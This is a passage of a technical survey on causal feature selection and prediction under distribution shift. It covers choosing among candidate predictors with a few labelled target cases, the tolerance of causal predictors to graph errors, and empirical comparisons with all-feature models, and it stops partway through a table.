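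## Choosing among candidate sets with a few labelled examples from the new domain

Worst-case methods need a guess about how far the new domain has shifted. A few labelled cases from that domain (cases with Y recorded) can replace the guess with a measurement. The 2026 paper by Kostin and colleagues that introduced the skin-cancer system is mainly about this situation. They work out how many labelled cases an analyst needs to choose well from a candidate collection, and when the collection doesn't help.

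### The margin between candidates

The analyst has many training cases, n labelled cases from the new domain, d features, and K candidate feature sets, which always include the set of all features. All predictors are linear. The *excess risk* of a predictor is its risk in the new domain minus the lowest risk that any linear predictor could have there. The *margin* of a candidate is its risk minus that of the best candidate.

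In the skin-cancer system with a shift of t = 3, the lowest possible risk is 1/3, the stable blanket has risk 1/2 and the all-feature predictor has risk 1.33. The excess risk is therefore 1/6 for the stable blanket and 1 for the all-feature predictor, so the all-feature predictor's margin is 0.83.

The analyst could also ignore the training data and fit a model to the n labelled cases alone. The excess risk of this *local model* is roughly proportional to d/n, so the model predicts poorly when n is small and is hard to improve on when n is large.

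### The procedure

1. Fit a linear model to the training data for each feature set in the collection. Split the labelled cases into two halves.
2. Fit the local model on the first half. Keep a candidate only if the average squared difference between its predictions and the local model's is at most a constant times (d + log(1/α))/n, where α is the accepted probability of failure. If no candidate passes, return the local model.
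3. On the second half, combine the surviving candidates into a weighted average, the *aggregate*.
4. Drop every candidate whose average squared difference from the aggregate exceeds a constant times (log K + log(1/α))/n, where K now counts only the survivors.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the remaining candidates. If a round drops nothing, return the aggregate. If it drops everything, return the candidate from that round that was closest to the aggregate.

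Step 2 guards against *negative transfer*, which is doing worse with the training data than without them. The permitted difference is about as large as the local model's error, so no candidate that passes can be much worse than the local model.

There are several ways to carry out step 3. Exponential weighting gives each candidate a weight proportional to exp(−n × its average error/β), where β sets how quickly a poor candidate loses weight. The STAR method takes the candidate with the lowest error, mixes it with each of the others in turn, and keeps the best of these two-candidate mixtures.

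### What the procedure guarantees

Kostin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the excess risk of the result is at most the smaller of these two quantities:

- C(d + log(1/α))/n
- ε* + Δmax + 3r

C is a constant and ε* is the excess risk of the best candidate. The first quantity is the local model's rate. In the second, r is the error due to the limited number of training cases, and Δmax is the largest margin that the labelled cases are too few to detect, or more exactly, the largest margin no greater than a constant times ε* + r + (log K + log(1/α))/n.

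Suppose the training data are unlimited and the best candidate is nearly ideal. Once every other candidate's margin exceeds a constant times log(K)/n, Δmax is zero and the result is as good as the best candidate. About log(K)/Δ labelled cases are therefore enough, where Δ is the smallest of these margins. Long lists of candidates are practical because this number grows only logarithmically with K. For example, 512 candidates need 2.25 times as many labelled cases as 16.

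The local model needs about d/ε cases to reduce its excess risk to ε. The number needed to choose a candidate doesn't depend on ε, so finding a very good candidate takes no more cases than finding a mediocre one with the same margin.

This result requires n to be at least of order d log d, and this minimum also grows with the ratio of the largest squared length of the feature vector to the smallest variance of the features in any direction. In the skin-cancer system, with the uniform noise that Kostin and colleagues use, the ratio is about 260, so the theorem doesn't cover samples of four or eight cases. In addition, r grows with the shift, because a small error in a fitted slope causes a larger prediction error when the features are far from their training values. A large shift therefore calls for more training data.

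### Why the lowest validation error can mislead

Plain selection, a simpler method, picks the candidate with the lowest average error on the labelled cases. Its general guarantee adds a term of order √(log(K)/n) to the best candidate's risk, while the guarantee for aggregation adds a term of order log(K)/n. With K = 16 candidates and n = 100 labelled cases, these terms are 0.17 and 0.03, ignoring constants.

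Plain selection needs many labelled examples when two candidates have similar risks but make very different predictions. The difference between their measured errors varies more by chance when their predictions are further apart, and this variation can hide a small difference in risk. Detecting a difference of Δ can take about 1/Δ² labelled examples.

Averaging the two predictors takes advantage of their disagreement, because the risk of an equal average is the mean of their risks minus a quarter of the average squared difference between their predictions. In the skin-cancer system at t = 1.22, the stable blanket and the all-feature predictor both have risk 1/2, and their equal average has risk 0.42.

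This advantage of aggregation mostly disappears when one candidate is nearly ideal. A candidate with a small margin must then make predictions close to those of the nearly ideal one, so the random variation in their comparison shrinks along with the margin. Plain selection therefore also needs only about log(K)/Δ labelled cases. Aggregation helps most when every candidate has a substantial excess risk and several are nearly tied.

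### Margins too small to detect

Kostin and colleagues prove that any method needs at least on the order of 1/Δ cases. In the example they use for the proof, each case has either trait X1 or trait X2, with equal probability. In training, the average of Y is a for both traits. In the new domain, the average stays at a for one trait and falls to zero for the other. One candidate uses X1 and the other uses X2, so one of them is exactly right and the other has excess risk a², which makes the margin Δ equal to a².

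The training data contain no information about which trait changed. With noise of variance 1, distinguishing a mean of a from a mean of 0 takes about 1/a² = 1/Δ cases. If n is at most 1/(16Δ), any rule that picks one of the two candidates will pick the worse one with probability at least 7/16 in at least one of the two possible new domains. In a version with a yes-or-no outcome, if n is at most 3/(28Δ), even a method that can return any predictor has an excess risk of at least Δ/8 with probability at least 3/8.

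A wrong choice does little harm, however. With two candidates, a margin too small to detect with n cases is at most about 1/n, and the loss from a wrong choice is no larger than the margin. Kostin and colleagues leave open whether the number of cases has to grow with log K.

### Why large shifts make the choice easier

In linear systems with additive shifts, the risk of a non-invariant set grows with t², so the number of labelled cases needed to reject it falls as 1/t². The table shows this for plain selection between the stable blanket and the all-feature predictor in the skin-cancer system, assuming normal noise and unlimited training data.

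| Shift t | Better predictor | Margin of the other | Labelled cases for a 95% chance of picking the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All features | 0.17 | about 27 |
| 1 | All features | 0.06 | about 370 |
| 1.5 | Stable blanket | 0.08 | about 240 |
| 2 | Stable blanket | 0.28 | about 30 |
| 3 | Stable blanket | 0.83 | about 6 |
| 5 | Stable blanket | 2.61 | 2 |

The choice is hardest near t = 1.22, where the two risks are equal and a mistake adds almost no risk. At t = 5, a mistake would multiply the risk by six, but two labelled examples are usually enough to avoid it.

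A large shift does not make it easier to choose between two invariant sets. The parents have risk 1 and the stable blanket has risk 1/2 at every t, so telling them apart takes about 16 cases however large the shift is. For large shifts, the guarantee is therefore only that the result will be no worse than the worst invariant set in the collection. If the collection is all sets that contain X1, the worst invariant set is the parent set, with risk 1. For an analyst who knows the graph and the shift set, the only invariant set in the collection is the stable blanket, so the guarantee improves to 1/2.

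### Simulations with four and eight labelled cases

Kostin and colleagues simulated the skin-cancer system with 1,000 training cases and either four or eight labelled cases. They compared three collections of candidate sets: one with the stable blanket and the full set, one with the eight sets that contain X1, and one with all 16 sets. Their curves show medians over 3,000 runs.

- When the shift was small, all three collections gave nearly the same risk as the all-feature predictor.
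- At medium shifts, four cases were too few to reject the unstable sets. The risk rose above that of the stable blanket, roughly in order of the size of the collection. With eight cases the rise was smaller and the results varied less.
- At large shifts, all three collections reached the stable blanket's risk of 1/2, even with four cases and no causal knowledge.

Causal knowledge therefore helped most at medium shifts with very few labels. With four labelled cases, step 2 fits a four-feature model to only two cases, so the guard can't have contributed much to the improvement.

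### Light-tunnel and gene data

The first test on real data used the light tunnel, the laboratory device that Kühne and colleagues also used. The outcome was the reading of one light sensor. The training data had 10,000 cases from each of three domains, two of which came from changing variables that were not among the features. The new domain came from changing another setting, which caused a strong shift. The candidates were the feature sets that Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP) accepted on the training domains.

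Over 50 runs, the all-feature predictor had the highest error in the new domain, followed by anchor regression and then by the model fitted on ICP's intersection. The aggregation procedure had low error with few labels and beat plain selection with more labels.

The second test used gene activity in single human cells. Kostin and colleagues took the ten most active genes, picked one at random as the outcome and used the other nine as features. They trained on unmodified cells and on three groups of cells in which a different gene had been suppressed. The new domain was the group whose features had shifted most. ICP accepted no feature set, probably because many unrecorded genes affect the recorded ones, so the candidates were the models for all 512 subsets of the nine features.

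The number of labelled cells ranged from 5 to 60. The paper plots the errors, averaged over 20 runs, but does not state in the text which method did best. Each error estimate came from only 62 held-out cells, which gives a standard error of about 18% if the noise is normal. The experiment shows that the procedure can run when invariance tests fail completely. But the experiment used no causal knowledge, so any gain would come from choosing among ordinary regressions.

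### Candidates that are not feature sets

The theory applies to any list of predictors, including ones not derived from causal graphs. In a third experiment, Kostin and colleagues predicted the brightness of the tunnel's light source from photographs, using the 512 features that a pretrained image network computes for each one. They built 21 candidates by applying three training methods to each of the seven combinations of three training domains. Two of the methods were designed to resist shifts, but when trained on all three domains they gave nearly the same model as the third, ordinary regression, and all three models had high error.

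Among the methods that used the labels, only the aggregation procedure matched the best candidate when labels were few and the local model when they were many. Plain selection did worse than the local model, even though a local model was among its candidates. These results are averages over only five runs.

A useful candidate can also rearrange the features. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025) give an example in *Adapting, Fast and Slow* with three digits, X1, X2 and X3. In training, Y is the last digit of X1 − X2, and in the new domain it is the last digit of X3 − X2. In both domains, noise leaves the result unchanged 91% of the time. If the digits are independent and uniform, every informative feature set fails in the new domain, because the parents of Y have changed. The subtraction has not changed, so a predictor trained on X1 and X2 works well when it receives X3 in place of X1.

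If the analyst doesn't know which digits matter, the method trains a predictor for every ordered choice of features, at most 98 in this example, and picks the one with the lowest error on held-out labelled cases from the new domain. The guarantee improves only with the square root of the number of labelled cases, as in ordinary selection among fixed predictors. But in this example the right candidate agrees with 91% of the labelled cases and a wrong one with at most about 20%, so ten cases would nearly always be enough to identify the right one.

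### Correcting a model instead of choosing one

Labelled cases can also be used to adjust a predictor. In the new domain of the skin-cancer system, the all-feature predictor is too high by t/3 on average. Subtracting its average error on n labelled cases reduces the risk to 1/3 + 1/(3n) for any t, which is 0.42 with four cases and 0.375 with eight. The best of the original candidates has a risk of at least 1/2 at large shifts. Correcting the intercept gives a lower risk than even a perfect choice among them once t is above 0.87 with four cases, or 0.61 with eight.

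The correction works because the shift changes a single constant. If the shift had also weakened the effect of Y on X3, the analyst would need to re-estimate a slope as well as the constant.

Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, develop this idea for linear systems in which Y causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. They consider three kinds of shift that change the mechanisms in only a few dimensions. Their approach uses training data and unlabelled cases from the new domain to identify what has stayed the same, and needs labelled cases only for the remaining correction. They prove that the number of labels required grows with the number of dimensions that changed, rather than the number of features.

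The right starting model depends on the kind of shift. For analysts who don't know which kind they face, Ha and Chen propose fine-tuning from several starting models and choosing among the results with a small labelled validation set. The error added by this choice grows only with the logarithm of the number of starting models, much as it does when choosing from the candidate collection.

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, tested this kind of adjustment on data from 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases. They first trained anchor regression, or a version of it built from decision trees, on the other databases. For the linear model, they then minimised

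squared error on the new patients + a × (squared distance of the coefficients from the original ones)

where cross-validation on the new patients chose the weight a. For the tree version, they kept the rules that sort patients into groups and updated only the prediction for each group.

They repeated this with samples of 25 or more patients. With very few local patients, the unadjusted external model was best. With more, the adjusted model was best, and with enough, a model trained only on local patients did as well or better.

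For five of the six main databases, a model trained only on the new hospital's patients needed about 1,500 to 15,000 of them to match the external model. The external data stopped helping at about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. For a children's hospital in China, the local model needed only about 100 patients to match the external one when the outcome was a later blood level of lactate or creatinine. These figures are for the tree version, which uses all the selected features, so they measure the value of adjusting a model, not of choosing an invariant set.

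### Limits of the guarantee

The margin theorem covers linear regression with bounded features and outcomes. Step 2 relies on a set of models that are plausible given the labelled cases, which is easy to compute for linear regression. *Help Me Help You* (2024) describes a comparable set for classifiers, but Kostin and colleagues leave extending their procedure to other kinds of model for future work.

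The procedure also needs two constants, which set how strict steps 2 and 4 are. The theorem requires them to exceed values that the analyst doesn't know. In the experiments, Kostin and colleagues set both to an upper estimate of the noise variance because this worked best in practice. This choice doesn't guarantee that the theorem's conditions hold.

The guarantee covers only the domain that supplied the labels. Suppose a hospital's labelled cases come from a period when t is 0.5. The procedure would correctly favour the all-feature predictor, but if t later rises to 5, that predictor's risk will be about six times the stable blanket's. The hospital would need new labelled cases to detect the change.

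## How much graph error a causal predictor can tolerate

A few labelled cases can show that a feature set has failed in the new domain. Without them, the analyst has to judge in advance how wrong the graph can be before the all-feature predictor becomes the better choice. Graph error can be measured by the number of wrong arrows, the probability of choosing the wrong feature set, or the strength of the link that the graph omits or wrongly includes. Researchers most often report the number of wrong arrows, which is the least informative of the three about prediction.

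### Counting wrong arrows

The *structural Hamming distance* (SHD) is the number of edge additions, deletions and reversals needed to turn an estimated graph into the true one. Peters and Bühlmann (2013) proposed the *structural intervention distance* (SID) in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*. It is the number of ordered pairs of variables (A, B) for which the estimated graph can lead to a wrong prediction of what happens to B when A is set. The prediction is made by comparing cases that share the same values of A's parents in the estimated graph.

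In one example, two linked causes each affect three other variables. Either adding a false arrow between two of the effects or reversing the arrow between the causes gives a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 1. The structural intervention distance (SID) is 0 for the false arrow and 8 for the reversal. A single wrong arrow among p variables can cause up to 2(p − 1) wrongly inferred intervention distributions.

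The choice of measure can change which discovery method looks best. In simulations with 40 variables and 100 cases, the PC algorithm had the lowest SHD of any method tested. But the graphs in its estimated equivalence class gave between 91 and 124 wrong answers on average. Greedy equivalence search, another standard method, gave 59 to 66, and graphs drawn at random gave 119. Peters and Bühlmann take this as a sign that PC finds links between variables more reliably than their directions.

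SID is more relevant to prediction, but it is still a poor guide. The table shows this for the skin-cancer system, where X1, X2 and X3 shift by t and the analyst predicts Y from its supposed parents. The table's figures and the break-even rates that follow are new calculations from the system's equations, not results from a published study.

| Error in the graph | SHD | SID | Supposed parents | Risk in new domain | Risk at t = 3 |
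|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | X1, X2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y → X4 missing | 1 | 4 | X1, X2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y → X4 reversed | 1 | 5 | X1, X2, X4 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| X2 → Y missing | 1 | 1 | X1 | 2 + t² | 11 |
| Y → X3 reversed | 1 | 5 | X1, X2, X3 | 1/2 + t²/4 | 2.75 |
| X2 → Y missing and Y → X3 reversed | 2 | 6 | X1, X3 | 2/3 + t²/9 | 1.67 |

The missing arrow from X2 increases the risk by far the most, even though it has the lowest SID of any error. The two reversals have the same SID, but one halves the risk and the other nearly triples it at t = 3. The graph with two errors predicts better than a graph with either harmful error alone, because the unseen rise in X2 makes the prediction too low while the shift in X3 makes it too high. This happens only because of the directions of the shifts. If X3 shifted downwards instead, the risk would be 2/3 + t².

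Later measures refine SID without solving this problem. *Adjustment Identification Distance* (2024) generalises it to other ways of computing causal effects from a graph. One version, which *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) reports alongside SHD, gives a score of zero to any graph that respects the true causal order. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) proposes a measure that uses data as well as the two graphs, so it can reflect the size of a mistake. These measures all concern the effect of setting a variable and don't account for which mechanisms will shift.

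Peters and Bühlmann also prove that SID is zero exactly when the estimated graph contains every true arrow, however many extra ones it has. Extra arrows can still add a little prediction error. For example, an analyst might wrongly add to the parents a feature W that has variance 1 and is independent of everything else. With n training cases, W's fitted coefficient is close to zero but has a variance of about 1/n. If W shifts by t, this variance adds about (1 + t²)/n to the risk, or 0.10 with 100 cases at t = 3.

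### Break-even error rates

Both harmful mistakes in the table make the parent predictor worse than the all-feature predictor at every t, because the all-feature risk is 1/3 + t²/9. We therefore need to know how often the analyst can make these mistakes before the all-feature predictor becomes the better choice overall.

Let R_c be the risk with the correct causal features, R_w the risk with the wrong ones, and R_a the risk of the all-feature predictor. If the analyst has the wrong set with probability q, the expected risk of the causal predictor is (1 − q)R_c + qR_w. Setting this equal to R_a gives the *break-even error rate*:

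q = (R_a − R_c)/(R_w − R_c)

The all-feature predictor is better even when the graph is right if R_a is below R_c, and the causal predictor is better even when the graph is wrong if R_w is below R_a.

For the parent predictor, R_c = 1. If the possible mistake is missing X2, then R_w − R_c = 1 + t² and the break-even rate is

(t²/9 − 2/3)/(1 + t²)

If the possible mistake is adding X3, then R_w − R_c = t²/4 − 1/2 and the rate is

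(t²/9 − 2/3)/(t²/4 − 1/2)

| Shift t | All-feature risk | Break-even rate for missing X2 | Break-even rate for adding X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 3% | 19% |
| 4 | 2.11 | 7% | 32% |
| 5 | 3.11 | 8% | 37% |
| 10 | 11.44 | 10% | 43% |
| No limit | No limit | 11% | 44% |

Even for an enormous shift, the parent predictor is better only if the chance of having missed X2 is below one in nine. The chance of wrongly including X3 can be about four times as high.

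These limits follow from each predictor's error under a shift of t. The all-feature prediction is off by t/3, the prediction without X2 by t, and the prediction with X3 added by t/2. Since the risk grows with the square of the shift, the limiting rate is the square of the all-feature error divided by the other predictor's error, which is (1/3)² = 1/9 for the missed parent and (2/3)² = 4/9 for the false one.

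At t = 5, the all-feature predictor's risk is 2.11 higher than that of the correct parents. If an analyst could either miss X2 or add X3, the causal predictor does better on average only when the two possible mistakes together raise its expected risk by less than 2.11. Missing X2 raises the risk by 26, and adding X3 raises it by 5.75. A 5% chance of missing X2 therefore raises the expected risk by 1.3, so the chance of adding X3 must stay below about 14%.

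Graph errors in small samples easily exceed these rates. With 50 cases, the neighbour search described earlier detects each parent only about 21% of the time, so its output would be a poor basis for a parent predictor at any shift. The search would need roughly 320 cases to reduce the chance of missing either parent to 3%, the break-even rate at t = 3.

Missing the parent X2 raises the risk so much only because X2 shifts. If X2 stays fixed while X3 shifts, leaving out X2 raises the risk from 1 to 2, whatever the size of t. The all-feature predictor still has the lower risk at moderate shifts, but its risk exceeds 2 once t is larger than √15, about 3.9. For those larger shifts, the causal predictor is better even if it is certain to have missed X2.

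### Why keeping a safe child helps

The parent predictor performs badly when the parents are misidentified, despite its reputation for safety. The same mistakes affect the stable blanket, {X1, X2, X4}, much less.

If the analyst misses X2, the features are X1 and X4, and the fitted predictor is X1/3 + 2X4/3. When X2 rises by t, Y rises with it and so does X4, which brings two thirds of the missed rise into the prediction. The risk is 2/3 + t²/9, only 1/3 more than that of the all-feature predictor at every t. The break-even rate is

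(2t² − 3)/(2t² + 3)

which is 71% at t = 3 and 89% at t = 5. If the analyst instead adds X3, the result is the all-feature predictor itself, so that mistake can never make the stable blanket a worse choice than using everything.

These figures assume that X4's mechanism stays fixed. If X4 also shifts by t, the risk of the stable blanket {X1, X2, X4} is 1/2 + t²/4. The all-feature predictor's risk also rises, to 1/3 + 4t²/9, because both of the target's children now bias its predictions in the same direction. Its risk is higher than the stable blanket's once t exceeds about 0.93.

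The children of Y help compensate for causes the analyst has overlooked, because they respond to anything that changes Y. Someone who doubts the list of parents should therefore be more reluctant to discard children than someone who doubts only which children will shift.

### What the rates assume

The break-even rates depend on the example's equal shifts, linear equations and two children. Changing any of these can alter the rates substantially.

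- **A smaller shift in the missed parent.** If X2 shifts only half as far as X3, the break-even rate for missing X2 rises from 3% to 10% at t = 3 and from 8% to 29% at t = 5.
- **Both children shifting.** If X3 and X4 both shift by t, the rate for missing X2 is 33% at t = 3 and 40% at t = 5. Adding X3 to the parents is then no worse than using all the features once t exceeds about 0.93.
- **More children.** With k children, of which only one shifts, the all-feature predictor gives each a weight of 1/(1 + k). The rate for missing a shifting parent can then never exceed 1/(1 + k)², which is 25% for one child, 11% for two and 3% for five. A system with many reliable symptoms leaves little room for error in a parent predictor.

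In a non-linear system, the added risk from using a wrong set need not grow with t², and the wrong predictor may also have to extrapolate. The formula for q still applies, but the analyst has to estimate its three risks differently. The calculation also assumes that each mistake adds a single known amount of risk. An analyst who is averse to large losses would require a lower error rate than the ones calculated here, since a missed parent at t = 5 gives a risk of 27.

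### How strong a wrong link can be

A mistake about a weak link matters less than the same mistake about a strong one. Suppose the effect of X2 on Y is a instead of 1, so that Y = X1 + aX2 + U_Y. Leaving X2 out then gives a risk of 1 + a²(1 + t²), while the all-feature risk stays at 1/3 + t²/9. An analyst who has certainly missed X2 still does better than the all-feature predictor if

a² < (t²/9 − 2/3)/(1 + t²)

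The right-hand side is the same expression as the break-even rate for missing X2. The effect has to be below 0.18 at t = 3 and below 0.28 at t = 5, and it can never exceed 1/3. In the training domain, an effect of 1/3 accounts for 10% of the variance in Y that X1 leaves unexplained. A regression of Y on X1 and X2 with about 240 cases would detect an effect of 0.18 four times out of five at the 5% level.

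A false parent behaves differently. Suppose X3 = cY + U3 + m3, and the analyst wrongly treats X3 as a parent. The risk is

1/(1 + c²) + c²t²/(1 + c²)²

The second term is largest at c = 1, the value in the running example, where the multiplier on t² is 0.25. The multiplier falls to 0.09 at c = 1/3 and at c = 3. A weak child gets a small coefficient, and so does a strong child, because its values are large. In both cases, a shift of fixed size changes the prediction less. The all-feature predictor still has a lower risk at every value of c, because it also uses X4 and so relies less on X3.

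### Bounds borrowed from the study of hidden causes

Statisticians who estimate causal effects have long asked how strong an unrecorded common cause would have to be to change their conclusions. This is *sensitivity analysis*, and one of its standard tools uses *partial R²*, the share of the remaining variance in one variable that another explains. The formula comes from Cinelli and Hazlett, and *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts it to treatments assigned to whole groups. For an outcome Y, a feature X and a hidden variable H, the squared error in the slope is

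[R²_Y × R²_X/(1 − R²_X)] × (variance of Y left over after X)/(variance of X)

Here H explains a share R²_X of the variance in X and a share R²_Y of the variance in Y that X leaves unexplained.

In the earlier hidden-variable example, X = H + U_X and Y = X + H + U_Y, H explains half the variance in X and a third of the variance in Y that X leaves unexplained, which is 1.5. The formula gives a squared slope error of 1/3 × 1 × 1.5/2 = 1/4, so the slope is off by 1/2. This agrees with the earlier result that a shift of t adds t²/4 to the risk.

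An analyst can also assume a limit on the strength of hidden causes and use it to bound the added risk. With the same variances, if hidden causes explain at most 10% of the variance in X and 10% of the variance in Y that X leaves unexplained, the squared error in the slope is at most 0.0083. A shift of t = 5 then adds at most 0.21 to the risk, compared with 6.25 for the hidden cause in the example.

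A common summary is the *robustness value*, the share of the variation in both the treatment and the outcome that H would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero. Another is the *E-value*, the risk ratio that H would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an observed risk ratio. For an observed risk ratio of 2, the E-value is about 3.4.

Neither number is enough to show whether a predictor is safe. The robustness value concerns whether an effect exists, but a predictor under a large shift also needs an accurate estimate of the effect's size. In the example, the robustness value is high, at 79%, but a hidden cause well below that strength adds 6.25 to the risk at t = 5.

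*Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) comes closer to the problem of a new domain. It examines how much an unrecorded variable can bias a trial's result when the result is applied to another population. Its two parameters are the share of the variation in treatment effects that the hidden variable explains and the share it explains of the variation in who took part in the trial. The variable causes bias only if both are above zero. The missed parent in the skin-cancer system works the same way. Most of the error it adds at large shifts is (at)², which is nonzero only if the parent affects Y and differs between the domains.

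*Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) proves a bound of the same product form without assuming linearity. The bound limits the correlation that remains between two variables after an imperfect adjustment. This remaining correlation can lead a discovery method to draw a false arrow.

All these bounds depend on a judgement about how strong the unseen influence could be. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) warns that users could report only favourable sensitivity levels, and recommends showing the full curve. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists handling several sources of bias at once as an open problem. A predictor built on a doubtful graph has this problem, since the graph may miss a hidden cause, leave out a parent and reverse an arrow at the same time.

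*Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why the range for a causal effect may be wide. Part of the range comes from limited data and may shrink with more cases, while the rest comes from hidden causes and will remain. If that remaining part includes both positive and negative effects, more observational data of the same kind are very unlikely to show which action is better. The method requires a known graph, so it does not cover uncertainty about the graph's arrows.

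### Why no general bound on prediction error is available

There appears to be no published general bound on a predictor's risk in a new domain based on the errors in its graph. The number of wrong arrows alone cannot give such a bound, because missing the single arrow from X2 adds a²(1 + t²) to the risk, which can be arbitrarily large. Any useful bound would have to limit the strength of the wrong links and the size of the shifts.

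*Probably approximately correct high-dimensional causal effect estimation given a valid adjustment set* (2024) bounds the error in causal effects estimated within one population when an analyst adjusts for too few variables. Let ε measure how strongly the treatment still depends on the omitted variables, and let α be the smallest probability of the treatment among comparable cases. The error in the estimated probability of the outcome is then at most ε/α, which is 0.1 when ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1. In some systems the error is at least ε/(16α), so no one can improve the bound by more than a constant factor. Extending the bound to prediction under shift would require accounting for the shift, which ε and α do not describe.

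A classifier that is almost perfectly invariant in training can still fail in a new domain. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a classifier that agrees with the ideal invariant predictor on almost all of the training data and makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model on the rest. If the new domain is far enough from the training domains, almost all of its cases fall in the region where the classifier matches the ordinary model, so it fails as that model does.

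### Experiments that damage the graph on purpose

Without a general bound, the remaining evidence comes from experiments that run a method on a graph with deliberate errors. The experiments below measure different things, but none measures prediction in a new domain where known mechanisms have shifted.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that uses a causal graph to work out which features drive a neural network's output. In simulated cells, the method had to rank the genes that control cell development above the others. A score of 100 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one. With the correct graph, the method scored 97.8. The table shows its scores after damage to the arrows among the controlling genes.

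| Damage | 25% of arrows | 50% of arrows | 75% of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| True arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

The same graph errors among background genes barely mattered, and every score stayed above 96. Michiels and colleagues suggest that false arrows do little harm because they reflect no real relationship, so training gives them almost no weight. This fits the calculation for the irrelevant feature W. But a reversed arrow reflects a real association, and in the skin-cancer system, training gives the reversed child X3 a weight of 1/2.

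The location of an error in the graph can matter more than the number of errors. *CAFÉ* (2025, unrelated to Han and colleagues' CAFE model) uses a causal graph to check whether a model still relies on a variable it was supposed to forget. It tested this check on control models that used neither that variable nor anything it affects, so every alarm was false. On the Insurance and Alarm benchmark networks, randomly adding, deleting or reversing 20% of the arrows caused false alarms on 27% and 40% of the controls, respectively. Adding a single false arrow from the forgotten variable to a feature that the control used caused false alarms on 93% and 80%.

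*Iterative Identification Closure* (2026) tested a method that decides which causal effects an analyst can calculate from a given graph. In 500 random graphs of six variables, at least 98.9% of the effects that the method declared calculable were still correct after the researchers removed or added up to 30% of the arrows. When they left out hidden common causes instead, about 96.5% were correct. The differences are small, but they suggest that overlooking hidden common causes is the most misleading of these errors.

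Some methods are hardly affected by a wrong graph because they use it only as a hint. *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (2025) replaced half of the known biological links in a model of gene activity with random ones. The share of variance the model explained after single genes were switched on or off fell only from 0.945 to 0.927. Such a model can learn much of what it needs from the data, so this result is little evidence of how well a predictor that drops every feature the graph labels unsafe would tolerate errors in the graph.

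Good accuracy on familiar data doesn't show that the graph is correct. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) built neural networks that pass information along a learned causal graph. For the weather-forecasting benchmark Hailfinder, whose true graph has 66 arrows, the learned graph had 22 wrong ones. Yet across their benchmarks, the networks were about as accurate with the learned graph as with the true one. This can happen because, as the earlier three-variable chain showed, graphs with opposite arrows can predict equally well until something shifts. Finding out how accurate causal models are on real tasks after a shift requires comparing them directly with all-feature models.

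### Marking an arrow as unknown

An analyst who doubts an arrow can leave its direction unspecified. In *Use What You Know*, Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network that predicts the results of interventions from data and whatever causal knowledge the user supplies. For each pair of variables, the user can state that one causes the other (directly or indirectly), that it does not, or that the relationship is unknown.

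They then corrupted this information in two ways on 100,000 simulated cases, starting from a complete and correct description. They either marked a share of the entries as unknown or gave the same share the opposite value. Predictions worsened rapidly as more entries were wrong, but only gradually as more were unknown. With every entry unknown, the network's average error was about the same as that of a network trained without causal information.

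In a two-variable example from the same paper, T causes Y with an effect of 0.25, and normal noise makes the direction impossible to learn from the data. A network given no information about the direction weights both directions equally, so its average predicted effect is 0.125. A network given the wrong direction, that Y causes T, predicts no effect, so its squared error is four times as large.

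If an analyst has no better weights than one half for each direction, stating a direction has a lower expected squared error than averaging over both only if the stated direction is wrong less than 25% of the time. This general rule follows from the earlier comparison of averaging with choosing one graph.

Reuter and colleagues assume no hidden variables and test interventions that set one variable to a chosen value. The same 25% threshold applies to the one-feature example when the mechanism of X shifts in a new domain. But the loss from leaving the arrow's direction undecided still grows with the shift, and only learning the direction can remove it.

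## Comparisons of causal and all-feature models on real data

In real data, the true equations and the size of the shift are unknown, but an analyst can fit a causal predictor and an all-feature predictor in one population and compare their errors in another. Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this for 16 prediction tasks in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* The all-feature predictor was best or tied for best in every task, in both the training domain and the new one. The first version of the paper was titled *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains*.

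### How Nastl and Hardt set up the comparison

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen come from TableShift, a benchmark of tables whose rows fall into natural domains, such as regions or types of health insurance. For each task, Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, and sorted the features into groups:

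- *Causal* features almost certainly affect Y, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.
- *Arguably causal* features include all the causal ones, plus any that affect Y but may also be affected by it, and any whose effect is plausible but uncertain.
- *Anti-causal* features are almost certainly effects of Y. Only five tasks have them.

For a diabetes diagnosis, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis and insulin can add weight. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

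The table describes four of the tasks. The last column gives the range of accuracies, from the weakest option, which may be a constant guess, to the strongest. These values are approximate because Nastl and Hardt plot the accuracies instead of listing them.

| Outcome | Training domain | New domain | Causal / arguably causal / all features | Accuracy in new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White respondents | Respondents of other races | 4 / 17 / 25 | 82.5–83.5% |
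| Income of $56,000 or more | Eight US regions | New England | 4 / 15 / 23 | 60–80% |
| Unemployment | High-school diploma or more | No diploma | 11 / 21 / 26 | 95–96% |
| Death in hospital | Patients not on Medicare | Medicare patients | 5 / 1,445 / 7,491 | 87–89% |

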